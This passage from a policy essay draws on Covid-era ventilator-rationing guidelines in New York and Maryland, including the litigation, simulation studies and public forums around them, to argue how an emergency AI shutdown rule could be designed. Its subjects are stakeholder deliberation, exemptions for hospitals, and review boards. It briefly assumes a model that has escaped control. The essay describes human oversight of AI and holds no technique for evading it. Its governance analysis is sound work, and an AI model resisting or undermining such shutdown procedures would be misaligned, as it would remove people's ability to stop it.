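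During the surge, on 7 April, Disability Rights New York filed a federal complaint about the guidelines. NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group, supported it nine days later, arguing that the guidelines would disqualify many disabled people because their underlying conditions could worsen symptoms and slow recovery. Ventilator users also sued, but in *Not Dead Yet v. Hochul* a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that they could not yet bring the case, because the state might never adopt the guidelines or apply them in a way that harmed the plaintiffs. They would have to wait for a more concrete threat, which might leave a court very little time to hear the case.

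An objection can still change a rule during an emergency, as happened in Alabama. According to Elson and colleagues, the state's 2010 plan denied ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" and to some people with dementia. Alabama withdrew those provisions, and by 8 April 2020 federal officials had closed the civil rights complaint about them. If people had been unable to challenge the plan once the emergency began, the state would have missed this chance to correct a ten-year-old mistake.

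### Did deliberation improve the rules?

Deliberating in advance improved parts of the ventilator rules. New York dropped several medical conditions from its list of automatic exclusions, and Maryland avoided penalising most chronic illness. But New York's rule might not have saved the most lives, which was its main aim. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied the rule to the records of 674 patients whom one hospital system had ventilated in spring 2020. All of them had received a ventilator, so the team knew who survived with one. In the simulation, rationing began once 95 per cent of the system's usual ventilators were in use.

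Under the guidelines, nearly one patient in four would have lost a ventilator or never got one, yet 44.4 per cent of these patients actually survived. Among the new patients who would have received the reallocated machines, 34.8 per cent survived. The guidelines would therefore have favoured the group with the lower survival rate, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.06). Much of the problem came from patients who had been on a ventilator for at least a week without improving as the guidelines required. About 61 per cent of them survived. The median patient spent 12 days on a ventilator, whereas the guidelines expected a marked improvement after five.

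Focus groups could not have caught this, because the drafters had influenza in mind and nobody had data on Covid. Walsh and colleagues also tried a revised rule that divided the lowest-priority patients by how ill they were on the day. They estimated that about 73 people who survived in reality would have been denied a ventilator or had one taken away under the original rule, compared with about 47 under the revised one. They tested the revision on the same patients who had exposed the fault, so it might do less well in another outbreak. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, have since built a way to compare eight rules, including Maryland's, but have not published the results.

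There is less evidence that deliberation made the rules more acceptable. The forums changed some attendees' minds, but disability advocates who did not attend objected to parts of both states' rules. *Including the public in pandemic planning*, a study of similar forums, warns that a small group may not represent wider public opinion and that policymakers may discount its views for that reason.

Deliberation didn't get the rules adopted either. Neither governor brought his state's rule into force, though Walsh and colleagues note one case of ventilator rationing in New York City that followed the guidelines. In *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) found public guidance in only 26 states. The forums did save some time, because Maryland's hospitals could start from the 2017 framework when the pandemic came.

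Politicians may be reluctant to endorse a rule about who might die until they have no alternative, and by then the public has no time to examine it. A legislature that wants an AI shutdown rule to work should therefore adopt it in full before an emergency occurs. If a governor must still approve the rule during the emergency, the earlier deliberation may have produced only a draft.

### Three ways to make up for what is lost

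Supporters of advance rules can answer that a provisional stop decides very little, because the official only has to pause the model until others can decide whose safety matters more. This answer works well for a model that writes advertisements but poorly for one that runs operating theatres or balances a power grid, where stopping the model immediately shifts the risk to patients or households.

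By the end of March 2020, nearly all of Maryland's hospitals and nursing homes had banned visitors, a measure that looked much milder than rationing. Elson and colleagues report that isolated nursing-home residents became depressed and lost their appetites, and conclude that institutions had clearly underestimated the harm. The forums had prepared people for a choice about ventilators that the state never had to make, but one of the hardest conflicts that spring was about visitors. This is the best evidence that some conflicts become apparent only in context. Temporary measures can also last, as the American emergency of 1979 has, so a provisional stop may end up settling the question.

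Regular revision is another remedy. New York's health commissioner called the guidelines "by no means final", but the state had taken eight years to get from the draft to that version. Maryland took five years to get from the first forum to the framework. A shutdown rule would be out of date much sooner than that, so its drafters should revisit it after every use, drill and false alarm, as well as on a fixed schedule. Even then, revision helps only later patients, not those harmed by the first version.

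Quick revision can also exclude the public. The Maryland hospitals agreed that people should be able to see their plan, but worried that publishing it would make it harder to change as evidence about the virus came in. They and the ethics network proposed posting the plan on a state website and passing comments to the hospitals. The network asked the governor to do this in August 2020 and had received no reply when Elson and colleagues wrote. For an AI rule, technical staff could update how they measure a failed restriction, as long as they published each change. Any change to who bears the risk would go back to stakeholders.

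The most convincing remedy is to involve those affected in the drafting, because this directly addresses the complaint that nobody asked them. The Maryland forums show that lay people can do this work well in half a day. But the people with most at stake may take over. A developer and a hospital association can send lawyers to every meeting, while the strangers whom an escaped model might harm have no association and don't know that they are the ones at risk. The rule would then probably have too many exceptions. DemocracyNext complains that public-input exercises run by AI companies have used narrow samples and filtered out people without knowledge of AI, which would exclude most nurses and patients.

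The Maryland results are mildly reassuring about self-interest. Health and disaster workers stood to gain if ventilators were allocated by value to others, yet only 12.7 per cent of them ranked that principle first, compared with 19.3 per cent of lay participants. But a company deciding whether its main product can be shut off has much more to lose than a nurse at a forum. An independent body should therefore choose the participants, mostly by lot, and reserve places for people who depend on the systems.

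None of these remedies gives the nurse someone to tell on the night. Maryland's ethics network gave hospital staff something similar. From March 2020 its working group met by video twice a week and heard from staff who couldn't find out how their own hospitals were allocating protective equipment. It also took disability groups' objections to the people who wrote the hospitals' plan. It had no power to block anything, which is probably why it could work during an emergency. The AI official could have a telephone line on which any hospital could report that a shut-off is endangering someone. The official would have to record each objection and the reply, but hospitals could not veto the decision.

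### What to decide before, during and after

| Question | Who decides, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk to patients is acceptable to protect people elsewhere? | Stakeholders, beforehand | People need hours to think about it and often change their minds |
| Which services are exempt, and for how long? | Stakeholders, beforehand | Hospitals need to prepare, and lobbying is easier to spot in a public process |
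| What happens if the review board is deadlocked? | Stakeholders, beforehand | Nobody yet knows which side the default will favour |
| Has the trigger fired, and which permitted measure fits? | The official, on the night | The answer depends on facts that did not exist earlier |
| Can a particular hospital switch to its fallback now? | The official, after asking the hospital | Only its staff know, and the answer may change within the hour |
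| Should the stop continue? | The review board, within days | Hospitals and the developer can report what the stop has actually done |
| Should the model return, who gets compensation, and what should change in the rule? | The board and stakeholders, over the following weeks | The people harmed are now known and can speak for themselves |

The hardest cases are conflicts that nobody discussed beforehand. The official must then make a value judgment, but stakeholders can limit its effect. They could require the official to choose the permitted measure that risks the least irreversible harm, counting harm both from the model and from stopping it, and to send the question to the board the next morning.

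For example, one of the three hospitals might have a patient in surgery when the order arrives. The official could reasonably give that hospital another hour. If the hospital is still asking for more time the next afternoon, the official would be deciding whose safety comes first, and the board should take over.
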